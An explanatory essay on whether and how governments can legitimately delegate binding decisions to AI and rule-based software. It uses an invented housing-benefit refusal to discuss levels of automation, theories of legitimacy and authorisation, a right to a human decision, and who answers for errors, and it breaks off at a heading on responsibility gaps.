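# Legitimacy, accountability and public acceptance when governments delegate authority to AI systems

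## What it means to delegate public authority to an AI system

Governments delegate public authority to an AI system when they let software make, or help make, decisions that legally bind people. Benefits offices use such software to pay or refuse claims, tax agencies use it to value homes, and some courts consult its estimates of a defendant's chance of reoffending. Officials have begun to draft laws and judgments with it, and one government has given a system the title of minister. People disagree about whether a state has the right to decide in this way at all, and about the facts of who really made a decision, who answered for it when it went wrong, and whether the public accepted it.

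### Public authority and its delegation

Public authority is the power of a state body to make decisions that legally bind people. State bodies routinely exercise it through administrative decisions. *Automated decision-making and good administration* (Roehl, 2023) defines an administrative decision as a legally binding decision about what is lawful in a specific case, for a specific person or firm. Granting unemployment benefit and refusing parole are both examples. The agency has more power than the person or firm, since it interprets the statute, employs the experts and can impose the penalty.

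To delegate public authority is to hand part of it, or the work that determines how it is used, to another person, body or system. States could not function without delegation. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, describe a traditional chain of authority that runs from civil servant to minister to parliament to electorate, with every link open to challenge. Legislatures also delegate power to bodies outside that chain, but keep some control over them. As Scharpf (2003) points out in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the laws governing independent central banks and regulators generally fix their purposes and means, and a political majority can reverse their choices or end their independence by ordinary legislation. In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Caputo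 (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, adds that American judges often lack the knowledge to tell whether an agency got a technical question right, but can still check whether it gave its true reasons and considered the whole record.

A formal delegation is one that a legal act creates and names. In a de facto delegation, a human keeps the legal power, but the system's output settles most outcomes. Engin and colleagues write that "deference in governing decisions is delegation by another name." They believe that human oversight is already becoming nominal in bail, immigration, welfare and child protection, though they argue this from principle and example rather than from counts of how often officials defer. Deference is hard to count because an official who agrees with the software in 95 cases out of 100 may be deferring to it, or may have read each file carefully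 and reached the same conclusions because the software was right. Only her decisions in cases where the software is wrong, and the file shows it, can indicate which she is doing.

An agency can also fully automate a decision even if no statute mentions software. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, included a project on automated decisions in the public sector in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform* reports that public law there developed to hold human officials to account, and that it remains unsettled whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function.

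### One refusal at five levels

An invented case illustrates the range of delegation. Ms Hart rents a flat and applies to her council for housing benefit. The council refuses because a payroll record lists her adult son at her address, and his wage puts the household above the income limit. But he moved out in March, as her landlord states in a letter in the file.

The lightest and most visible form of delegation is *a title without powers*. Suppose the government appoints an AI system "Commissioner for Fair Housing" and gives it a portrait and a press office, but the system plays no part in deciding Ms Hart's claim. A caseworker, Mr Lowe, reads the file, misses the landlord's letter, refuses the claim and signs the decision. He could have decided otherwise, his manager can still overrule him, and a tribunal can still overrule the council.

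With *advice to a decision-maker*, software summarises the file and recommends refusing the claim. No rule obliges Mr Lowe to follow the recommendation or to open it. He still signs the decision, and he can still grant the claim. But he will now learn about the letter only if the summary mentions it or if he reads the file itself, with forty more files waiting.

*A score the official must consider* adds a duty. A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something, in this case to misreport income. Council policy requires Mr Lowe to look at Ms Hart's score, which is 83 out of 100, and to write a justification if he pays any claim that scores above 80. He signs the decision and can legally change the outcome, but the policy makes refusing Ms Hart less work than paying her.

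With *a decision that stands unless a human changes it*, the software puts a refusal in a queue, and the refusal takes effect after five working days unless someone intervenes. The letter carries the signature of Mr Lowe's manager, who has 900 cases in the queue and opens perhaps thirty. She could change the outcome, but if she never opens the file, the refusal becomes an automated decision in the strict sense, meaning that it has legal or similar effect and no human considers its merits before it takes effect.

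*A decision no human sees* is at the far end of the range. The software matches the records, applies the income limit and sends the letter the same night, over the printed name of the head of benefits. No official knew of the outcome beforehand, so none could have changed it. Only Ms Hart can now start a correction, by asking for a review or lodging an appeal, and to do that she has to understand the letter and find the time.

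Governments already delegate decisions to software. Dutch authorities had fully automated minor traffic fines and student grants by 2002, according to research that Roehl cites. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) studied four areas of Danish administration and found that in three of them (illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation) software completed 70 to 80 per cent of decisions with no official involved. Property valuation alone accounts for about 1.7 million decisions a year. When a case was complicated or data were missing, the software passed it to an official with a suggested next step, and the official then returned it to the software. In the fourth area, which helps people back to work after long illness, officials handled every case. A single office can therefore work at several levels of automation on the same day, and the level depends more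 on the individual decision than on the agency. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) explains that on 5 February 2026 British data protection law replaced a general ban on wholly automated decisions, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive regime that includes safeguards.

Official terms do not match these distinctions. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) applies the term "automated decision-making" to any use of digital technology that assists a decision. That definition includes both Mr Lowe's optional summary and the letter that nobody saw. Two countries' figures for "automated decisions" may therefore cover quite different things.

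The five levels also do not rank how much influence the software has in practice. If Mr Lowe accepts every recommendation unread, while a manager in the next council opens every file in her queue, his software's "advice" determines more cases than her software's "default".

### Rules, statistical models and language models

The software behind Ms Hart's refusal could work in three quite different ways, and the explanation that the council can offer her varies accordingly.

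In a system of fixed rules, programmers write the benefit regulations as instructions: add up the wages of every adult at the address, compare the total with the limit, and refuse the claim if the total is higher. The same facts always give the same result. An auditor can go through the steps and find the one that failed, which in this case is the step that used an out-of-date address. But if a rule is itself unlawful, the system will repeat the same wrong for everyone the rule applies to.

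Developers fit a statistical model to thousands of past claims instead of giving it such a list. The fitting procedure identifies features that were associated with misreporting, such as frequent moves or irregular pay. The model's output for Ms Hart is an estimate about people with similar records, so it can be accurate even though she told the truth. The estimate also depends on whom the council chose to investigate in the past. If inspectors investigated one estate more than others, the data will contain more offenders from that estate.

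A large language model is trained on a very large body of writing and generates text. Given the whole file, it might well find the landlord's letter that Mr Lowe missed, and it can draft a fluent refusal with reasons. But those reasons are also generated text, and may not describe what in the file produced the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with the American rule, which Caputo discusses, that an agency must give its actual reasons and not plausible ones assembled afterwards. Caputo is still hopeful, because he thinks techniques for inspecting a model's internal workings and its written reasoning could give a fuller guarantee than a human agency can. Engin and colleagues are more worried by "agentic" systems, which plan and adapt over a sequence of actions instead of executing rules specified in advance. Such a system might write to the landlord, query the payroll office and close the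 claim, and the council would then have to account for all of those actions as well as the result.

The best-known controversies span all three techniques. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised hundreds of thousands of unlawful welfare debts, used a fixed calculation. COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is a statistical model. Diella, Albania's AI "minister", runs on a language model.

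The level of authority delegated to a system varies independently of the technique it uses. Three Danish systems fully automated about the same share of decisions, although the one for illness benefits used fixed rules, the one for property valuation added a model trained on past data, and the one for farm subsidies added image recognition. Roehl interviewed 43 insiders of Danish administration, and most of the risks and opportunities they described seemed tied to how far a decision was automated, not to the technique. His article on the interviews is weak evidence about language models because he submitted it in January 2022, before they had reached most offices.

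### Legitimacy and accountability

People who argue about AI in government often use the word "legitimate" in two senses without noticing. An authority has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide, and perceived legitimacy if people believe that it has that right and accept its decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the perceived sense, which it calls descriptive, to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on belief. The council's refusal letter to Ms Hart could have either kind of legitimacy without the other. She might accept a letter that the council had no power to send, or reject a lawful and well-reasoned one because a machine wrote it. The political theorist David Beetham tried to connect the two senses by arguing that power is legitimate when its holders can justify it in terms of people's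 own beliefs. On his account, Ms Hart's acceptance would do little to show that the decision was legitimate if she would object on learning how the council had reached it.

Scharpf, writing about the European Union, argues that legitimacy gives people a reason to comply with decisions that go against their interests, even when they could disobey with few consequences. The need for justification therefore grows with what a decision takes from people. A council needs a stronger justification for letting software refuse residents help with their rent than for letting it time traffic lights. Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy ("government by the people"), which comes from citizens' say over what government does, from output legitimacy ("government for the people"), which comes from policies that solve common problems. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*,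 objected that this leaves out the "black box" between input and output, which Schmidt called throughput. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge throughput by the accountability of policy-makers and by how transparent, inclusive and open the process is.

For Ms Hart, input legitimacy depends on whether elected representatives set the income limit and approved the use of the software. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether she can see the payroll record, correct it, and get a reason she can check. Output legitimacy depends on whether the scheme pays the right people on time. The usual arguments for automation (speed, consistency, fewer errors) are almost entirely about output legitimacy.

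Schmidt and Wood report that scholars often assume good results can offset a lack of participation, or the reverse. In their account, good procedure cannot make up for bad results or limited participation, but bad procedure can discredit both the results and the participation. Scharpf accepts that trade-offs exist but denies that strength in one dimension can fully replace another. A government that defends an AI system only by its accuracy is therefore relying on good results to make up for more than either account allows.

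Accountability is narrower than legitimacy and easier to check for. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. If Ms Hart appeals, the council is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. The council explains the refusal, and the tribunal asks why nobody took account of the landlord's letter, finds the refusal wrong, and orders the council to pay. If the council only publishes its source code, it is being transparent, but it has not given an account to anyone until a specific body examines the code and can question the council about it. A public consultation before the launch does not qualify either, because accountability in this sense concerns what the actor has already done.

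Scholars disagree about whether the last step, facing consequences, is necessary. Some think explanation and debate are enough. Bovens holds that consequences must be possible, even if nobody imposes them, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He counts informal consequences, such as a ruined reputation, and accepts that consequences may come from a second body. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish an agency may report to a parliament that can press the minister.

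Software fits this last element worst. Engin and colleagues distinguish an answerable system, whose outputs people can log, inspect and audit, from an accountable person or institution, whom others can sanction, remove or overrule. The council in Ms Hart's case can still be overruled even when none of its staff saw her file. Roehl and Crompvoets describe a similar principle of good administration, under which an agency may not pass its responsibility to the software supplier or escape it by pleading that "the computer says no". It is harder to say whether a council that never looked at the file can give an explanation worth hearing.

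These questions need different kinds of evidence. A poll may show that most people would accept Ms Hart's refusal from a machine, but a court has to rule on whether the refusal was lawful, and its ruling will not show whether claimants accept the result. An audit of ten thousand refusals can expose a pattern of error that no single appeal would reveal. To find out why Mr Lowe missed the letter, researchers have to watch officials work with good and bad advice, or an inquiry has to summon the officials and ask them.

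## Arguments about what makes delegation legitimate

Even if Ms Hart's council proved that its software rarely makes mistakes, or that most residents are happy with it, she could still ask what entitles the council to decide her claim this way. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that writers on automated decisions often confuse that question with whether a system is fair or whether the public accepts it. Philosophers and lawyers have given five main answers to her question, which appeal to better results, authorisation by voters, reasons that citizens can know, participation, and the presence of a human decision-maker.

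Several of these answers draw on the political philosopher David Estlund, who distinguishes a state's legitimacy from its authority. Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* explains that a state has legitimacy in Estlund's sense if the process that produced its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them, and authority if its commands can create moral duties. The council needs only legitimacy to withhold the rent money, but it also needs authority if Ms Hart is to have a duty to accept the refusal.

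### Better results

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of authority that depends on results. Under his "normal justification thesis", someone has authority over you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following their directives than by relying on your own judgment. A pharmacist has authority over a patient's dosage because the patient wants to get well and is more likely to do so by following the label than by working out the dose himself. The directive replaces the patient's own calculation rather than adding to it. Raz calls such a directive an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* illustrates the idea with a commissioner, whose role is a reason to leave favouritism out of official decisions.

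Raz wrote about people and institutions, but his thesis extends easily to Mr Lowe and his software. Mr Lowe has reason to pay eligible tenants and refuse the rest. If he gets 92 claims in 100 right on his own and 97 right by following the software's recommendations, he does this better by following them. The argument assumes that each claim has a right answer regardless of who decides it, that the software reaches that answer more often than Mr Lowe does, and that greater accuracy is enough to justify letting the software decide.

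Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, support the middle assumption by citing well-documented errors and biases in how officials think, alone and in groups. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) give the fullest legal version of the argument in *Regulating by Robot*, which examines whether American agencies may use machine learning to make rules and decide cases. They consider the doctrines that seem most likely to forbid it, including limits on delegation, due process, equal protection and the duty to give reasons, and conclude that such systems "can comfortably fit" within them.

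A machine-learning system cannot run until someone has stated its goal mathematically, so it has less room to depart from Congress's "intelligible principle" than an official applying a vague statute. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) suggests that algorithms may for this kind of reason be "more faithful agents of democratic institutions". The Supreme Court's due process test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) weighs the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. Because it gives so much weight to error, the test tends to favour whichever process makes fewer mistakes. Coglianese and Lehr add that legality is only one criterion and that agencies may need further safeguards even where the law requires none.

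The main difficulty is that somebody has to choose the goal, and no amount of data can show how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. Suppose the council tries two settings on 1,000 past claims. The strict setting refuses 30 eligible people and pays 10 ineligible ones, while the lenient setting refuses 12 and pays 40. The strict setting makes fewer mistakes, 40 against 52. But if refusing an eligible tenant is three times as bad as paying an ineligible one, the lenient setting is better, with a weighted total of 76 (3 × 12 + 40) against 100 (3 × 30 + 10).

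Such choices can also affect many jurisdictions at once. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, observes that the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use one definition of fairness rather than another. Previously, nobody outside the legislatures and courts had such wide influence.

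*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that expertise cannot settle which values should constrain AI systems. Knowing for certain which values were correct might justify imposing them, but we don't know, and we disagree about how to find out. The democratic proposal is to provide a political justification instead, by giving everyone affected by a system's constraints a say in setting them.

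Defenders of automation reasonably reply that officials make the same trade-off without admitting it. An official may be strict on Mondays and lenient before a holiday, and nobody voted on either. Using a model requires someone to express the trade-off as a number, which an elected council can then debate. But this helps only if the council sees the number. If a contractor chooses it and the contract keeps it confidential, the choice is just as political as before and harder to find.

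Raz's thesis also supports the refusal of Ms Hart's claim less strongly than one might infer from the 97 per cent figure. Under the thesis, Mr Lowe should defer to the software where doing so makes him more accurate, which may depend on the type of file. Trusting it may help him add up wages but mislead him about who lives at an address, particularly when a landlord's letter contradicts the payroll record. The council could find out by checking a few hundred files that contain such conflicts. Until it does, the software's overall accuracy gives him a reason to defer in general, but only a weak one in Ms Hart's case.

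### Authorisation

Lazar argues that competence is not enough to make power legitimate, because a benevolent dictator may govern well and still have no right to govern. In his view, those who exercise power over their equals need permission from them, given through democratic institutions. He wants every exercise of governing power to have an audit trail showing who made the decision, who authorised that person or body, and so on back to the people. For housing benefit, the trail would have to connect Mr Lowe to the voters through the council and the legislature.

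Software can break the chain of authority from a legislature to a decision even when nobody means to break the law. Suppose a statute counts the income of adults who "live in the household", but a contractor writes a rule that counts the income of anyone whom a payroll record has placed at the address in the past twelve months. The contractor has changed who qualifies, and a claimant can lose her benefit under a rule that no elected body adopted. Lazar gives a larger example from online copyright. Governments left enforcement to digital platforms, which avoid liability if they remove pirated material promptly. The platforms therefore built systems that remove too much, and in his view they rewrote copyright law without the authority to do so.

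It is less clear whether an AI system can itself be a link in the chain or only a tool that a link uses. A person in the chain receives instructions, interprets them, explains the result to a superior, and can lose the job. A calculator does none of this, and nobody thinks a clerk who uses one has delegated anything. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) places AI systems between the two. It describes them as drawing authority from correct procedures and delegated mandates, although they cannot take part in the exchange of reasons that, according to Jürgen Habermas, makes authority legitimate. It concludes that institutions must keep testing this authority by the standards that apply to human officials. It also warns that a loss of legitimacy extends to whoever delegated the authority, and cites a state that gave educational decisions to an algorithm and then could not defend them because nobody could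 see how it had reached them.

Governments have an obvious reason to call an AI system a "tool", because the official who signs has then made the decision and the chain of delegation is intact. This is often correct in law, but the same argument would cover the manager who signs 900 refusals and opens only thirty of the files. A better test is whether the official could give a reason for the outcome other than that the software produced it. Mr Lowe could do so if he had read the file, but the manager could not, so in her office the software is acting as a link in the chain even though she signs the decisions. Whether anyone can then fairly be blamed for a mistake is a separate question about responsibility gaps.

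Lazar argues that authorisation resembles consent, which matters partly because people can withdraw it. Voters need not approve each official in advance, but they must be able to learn enough about how officials use power to change their minds. This is his answer to the objection that real chains of authorisation are thin even without computers, since voters did not choose Mr Lowe and know nothing about him. Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up some litter cannot show that anyone appointed her. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority, which would make authorisation depend on what the public can find out.

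Erman (2025), in *Automated Public Decision-Making and Democratic Legitimacy*, argues that different kinds of automated decision call for different democratic considerations. That fits the housing case, where elected councillors can authorise a fixed income test by voting for it, because the software applies the rule they vote for. With a statistical model, they can vote only for a goal and a set of data, and the fitting procedure later produces the rule.

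### Reasons that citizens can know

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people have an interest both in the state treating them as equals and in being able to see that it does, because they disagree about justice, make mistakes, and tend to favour their own interests when judging other people's. Some democratic theorists have extended this argument from legislatures to officials who use machine learning. On their view, a decision must serve the ends the legislature chose and rest on reasons that connect those ends to the facts of the individual case, and both the person affected and the wider public must be able to learn those reasons.

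The requirement about individual facts rules out penalising or refusing someone only because of statistics about similar people. A police officer may fine a driver because a camera recorded her speeding, but not because she drives a sports car and people in sports cars often speed. This holds even if the statistics are sound and she was in fact speeding. Ms Hart's payroll record is like the camera reading because it is about her household, though it may be wrong. Her risk score of 83 is more like the sports car. A council could properly use the score to decide which files to check, but a refusal based on the score alone would not give a reason about her.

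Lazar derives a similar requirement from the idea of authorisation. Governing power must stay within limits, follow fair procedures and belong to those with a right to it. Citizens can hold the powerful to these conditions only if they can tell whether the conditions are met, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions to a reasonably competent member of the public. The public needs to know what rule the system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and which people made the choices that led to it. Lazar does not ask for a technical account of every part of a model. He notes that such a public explanation showed that Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a rule it should never have used.

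The usual objection to requiring explanations is that most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has three features that government by algorithm often lacks: researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. When a judge detains a defendant because of a risk score, nobody can learn what that defendant would have done if released. Housing benefit falls between medicine and bail. The council can check whether Ms Hart's son had moved out, so it can measure its errors better than a bail court can. But it saves money when it refuses her, so she has less reason to trust it than to trust her doctor.

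Others object that human minds are opaque too. We seldom know why an official decided as he did, and his stated reasons may be inventions after the fact. Lazar answers that the explanations he wants concern the procedure, the evidence and the reasons on record. An institution can document these without reading anyone's mind, whether a person or a machine did the work. This seems right for systems that apply fixed rules, but less so for a language model, whose written reasons may not be the real ones.

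Some philosophers deny that a government is legitimate only if ordinary observers can tell that it is. If they are right, secrecy gives citizens cause for suspicion but does not by itself make power illegitimate. Lazar compares a community that relies on models nobody can explain to someone who takes every decision from a horoscope and, by luck, does well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. The analogy is more persuasive for individuals than for states, since no community understands all its own decisions, and Lazar claims only that opacity makes a community less self-determining than it could be.

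*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes the related claim that decisions without reasons people can understand look arbitrary even when they are correct, and that agencies endanger the state's right to govern through law when they weaken reason-giving, record-keeping and appeals. But its framework is sociological, so the claim is mainly about perceived legitimacy, and survey experiments can test part of it.

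Lazar thinks that the duty to explain is owed first to the political community, and that an account of the whole system can often satisfy it. The council might publish an excellent account of its software and still send Ms Hart a letter that never mentions the payroll record. Christiano's followers would object that she, too, must be able to learn the reason for the decision.

### Participation

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. He models his argument on Estlund's discussion of "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund pointed out that if good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people are better at identifying good outcomes, then those people apparently ought to rule. He rejected this conclusion because a procedure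 must be justifiable to the people under it in terms they can understand, and the experts' superior knowledge may not be justifiable in those terms. Danaher extends the concern from experts to software, arguing that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it reduces people's ability to participate in and understand the procedures that govern them.

He separates two complaints that critics often treat as one. A system is hidden if its owners collect and use data without people's knowledge or consent, which is mainly a privacy problem. It is opaque if people cannot follow its reasoning, even when nobody is concealing anything. Disclosure can solve only the first problem. His example of opacity is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but books may sit beside kitchenware, and no one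 can find anything without the algorithm's directions.

Danaher thinks it is not enough for citizens to understand a system's purpose, as the warehouse workers do, because treating people as moral equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors that lead to a coercive decision, though not every line of code. He doubts that governments can simply insist on understandable systems, because trade secrets protect many of them, machine learning produces rules that even its programmers struggle to interpret, and each new program is built on many others.

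Even so, he does not recommend dismantling them. Algorithms can help an understaffed tax agency find evasion, and they may be fairer than officials with unconscious prejudices, although they can also reproduce those prejudices. He considers several ways to keep people involved and finds problems with each. Human reviewers may be unable to follow an opaque system, and if only specialists can follow it, power passes to them. Personal AI assistants might explain decisions to citizens, but most people would depend on someone else to build the assistant. He also cites chess teams that pair a person with a computer, in which top players can do worse because they overrule the machine too often. If deferring to the machine gives the best results, the person may have little to do in such a partnership.

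*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of the public's rights and of the duties that government owes. On this view, a council's opaque system could be legitimate if the council honoured those rights in another way, for instance by having an official decide every disputed claim afresh. Danaher's argument would still count against such a system.

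In Ms Hart's case, "participation" could mean taking part in making the scheme, as a voter, or contributing evidence to the decision about her own claim. The landlord's letter was participation in the second sense, but it had no effect because Mr Lowe did not read it. Putting a human in charge therefore does not guarantee that a claimant's evidence is considered. A fixed-rule system with a clear notice ("we believe your son lives with you; tell us if this is wrong") might give her more influence over the result than Mr Lowe did.

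### A right to a human decision

Critics of automation often ask for a right to have a person decide. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also think that relying on quantifiable information changes the nature of the decision by leaving out everything else. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) are much more favourable to automation, but according to a summary of their work, they also urge agencies to keep ways for officials to engage empathically with the public.

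Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines the strongest case for such a right and rejects it. He begins with Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, until a conscientious official looked into it. Her case closely resembles Ms Hart's. Huq points out that a right to "some human involvement" would be empty, because people design every system, choose its data and maintain it. The right must instead require a person to look at the case after the machine has classified it.

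Huq does not think that accuracy justifies a right to a human decision, because machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks that suit machines. He does not think that dignity justifies it either, since a claimant may find it more humiliating to explain her troubles to a hurried stranger than to fill in a form. His most original argument, about appeals, is that cases like Taylor's draw attention to the errors that reviewers correct and away from the errors that they introduce.

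Appeals could add more errors than they correct. Suppose 40 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and 200 people appeal, 30 of them wrongly refused and 170 rightly refused. If reviewers correct 24 of the 30 wrong refusals and mistakenly reverse a tenth of the 170 right ones, total errors fall from 40 to 33. If they mistakenly reverse a fifth, errors rise to 50. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of school grades, which review may make less accurate if wealthy parents of students who earned low marks bring most of the appeals.

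Huq supports the worry with evidence from criminal justice. After the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and studies of probation officers found that overriding a risk tool reduced its accuracy. The sentencing evidence is weaker, because the guidelines were a simple chart and a difference between two judges does not show which was wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) shares the doubt about reviewers but reaches a conclusion less favourable to automation, arguing that a rule requiring oversight may make a bad algorithm look respectable without fixing it.

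Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. Under this right, the system must at a minimum avoid flawed training data and meet common performance standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality. Courts and regulators would assess the whole system's performance and order improvements that help everyone. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up the proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

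Two parts of this argument look weaker when applied to Ms Hart. Huq says that a claimant's new facts often cannot matter where the law uses a closed list of criteria. But Ms Hart is disputing a fact the list covers, namely who lives in her flat. Although better address data would prevent the next such error, she owes rent this month. An individual appeal may be a clumsy way to improve the system, but it is the only remedy that reaches her in time.

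Huq also excludes machines from decisions that call for ethical judgment because, he argued, they cannot make such judgments. That limit reflected the technology of 2020. Language models now produce detailed arguments on moral and legal questions, so anyone who wants to reserve these judgments for people will need a reason of principle, and Huq was unable to find one.

### Common conditions and remaining disputes

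Most of these writers could accept a benefits system if an elected body set the income limit, approved the use of software, and decided how to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful payments. The council would also have to be able to state the rule and the evidence behind a refusal, regularly compare the software's results with files that officials had checked by hand, and publish the errors. A person would need the power to correct those errors. Huq, however, would want proof that individual review reduced errors overall, and Danaher would doubt that reviewers could follow a complex model.

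The disagreement is sharpest when the more accurate system is the one nobody can explain. A model of this kind might wrongly refuse 20 tenants in every 1,000, while a simple rule that anyone can check wrongly refuses 35. Someone who cares only about results must choose the model, even though no one could tell the 20 why they were refused rent money. Those who think explanation is essential must accept the 15 extra wrongful refusals that come with the rule. Lazar allows that a good enough end can override the objection to unaccountable power, but insists that something wrong remains even then. With better measurement, the council could count more accurately how many tenants each option affects, but it would still have to decide how much an explanation is worth.

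Huq also disagrees with Solove and Matsumi about when a person must be involved. Huq argues that people can do their part beforehand, by designing and testing the system well. Solove and Matsumi argue that some decisions about human lives need human judgment in the case itself, though they concede that people often do badly at reviewing an algorithm's output. An official who reads Ms Hart's file before seeing any recommendation would meet their concern better than one who reviews a refusal afterwards, but doing so would use up most of the time the council bought the software to save.

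## Arguments about who is accountable

Even if the council was entitled to use software, it refused Ms Hart's claim by mistake, and she may want someone to answer for that. The candidates include the software itself, the people who built and sold it, the council, the caseworker who signed the letter, and the minister in charge of the scheme.

### Whether an AI system can answer for itself

Bovens assumes that the actor who answers to a forum is a person or an organisation. An AI system is neither, but it might still manage some of the four steps of accountability: explaining, answering questions, being judged and facing consequences.

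Explanation is the easiest of Bovens's requirements for software to meet. A fixed-rule program can print every calculation behind a refusal, and a language model can write a page of reasons. But Bovens also requires that someone be obliged to explain, and here that is the council, which decides whether the software keeps records and who may see them. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) reports that the automated benefits systems of Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and law behind each step of a decision.

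A tribunal could also ask a language model why it had disregarded the landlord's letter, but the answer might be no more reliable than the model's written reasons. The tribunal would learn more by having someone run the software again without the payroll record to see whether the refusal disappeared. The council would have to allow this test.

The tribunal can find the output wrong or the system too inaccurate to use. The council can then retrain or withdraw the software, which may improve later decisions. But the software has no money to repay Ms Hart and no job to lose, and the council bears the cost of withdrawing it. Bovens adds that accountability also affects conduct in advance. Mr Lowe may read a file more carefully if he expects a tribunal to ask about it, whereas a risk model computes the same score whether or not anyone will review it.

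### How discretion moved to system designers

The caseworker used to be the obvious person to ask about a decision, because he had discretion to use his own judgment. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how officials lost that discretion in two areas of Dutch government. Officials who awarded student grants originally knew many of the applicants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and decided that a girl needed less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

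Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officers in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student formally objected. Bovens and Zouridis call the original arrangement a street-level bureaucracy and the second a screen-level one. It becomes a system-level bureaucracy when applicants enter their own data and the remaining staff mostly maintain the software, run the organisation, or deal with queries and objections.

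Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider why a driver had been speeding. Under the new system a camera photographed the number plate and a computer sent out a fixed fine. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if a road sign was missing, but the new law did not permit this.

Bovens and Zouridis see gains in having software make decisions, since it cannot take account of things an official might happen to notice, such as who came by car. But they argue that discretion had moved to the designers, lawyers and IT staff who decide how to define a vague term or which databases to link, and whose choices affect every case. The designers of the student grant system, for example, coded the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis regard this work as a form of legislation,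 and they found no explicit debate about the change in either area they studied.

Citron describes a worse example from Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised. The state took about two years to correct it, even though newspapers had reported it. Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions throughout, and had to enter fictitious data to get around its errors. They knew some of the rules were wrong but had no power to change them.

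### Many hands

Asking the designers is harder than asking a caseworker because there are so many designers. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, calls this "the problem of many hands". By the usual standard, people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. In Ms Hart's case, the programmer never saw her file, the official who bought the software never saw the address rule, and Mr Lowe did not know the rule existed.

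One response is to blame only the organisation. Thompson objects that this makes its members either all equally blameworthy or all excused, however much each contributed, and that individual officials still have to carry out any reforms. He prefers to ask a narrower question, such as who left out a check on whether an address was current, which may be answerable even if no one can say who caused a council's wrongful refusals. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because a competent official should expect common kinds of fault, which surely include out-of-date addresses.

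Thompson accepts that individuals may still not be fairly to blame for all of the harm. He therefore wants inquiries to look separately for personal mistakes and structural defects, and governments then to name specific people to monitor the structure. He cites as a warning the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to assign individual blame. It reported that "information was not shared", which left reformers unsure whose job to redesign. In Ms Hart's council, a named officer might have to check a sample of refusals every month. Thompson admits that this involves more people, but it makes clear whom to ask if the same failure happens again.

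### The responsibility gap and its critics

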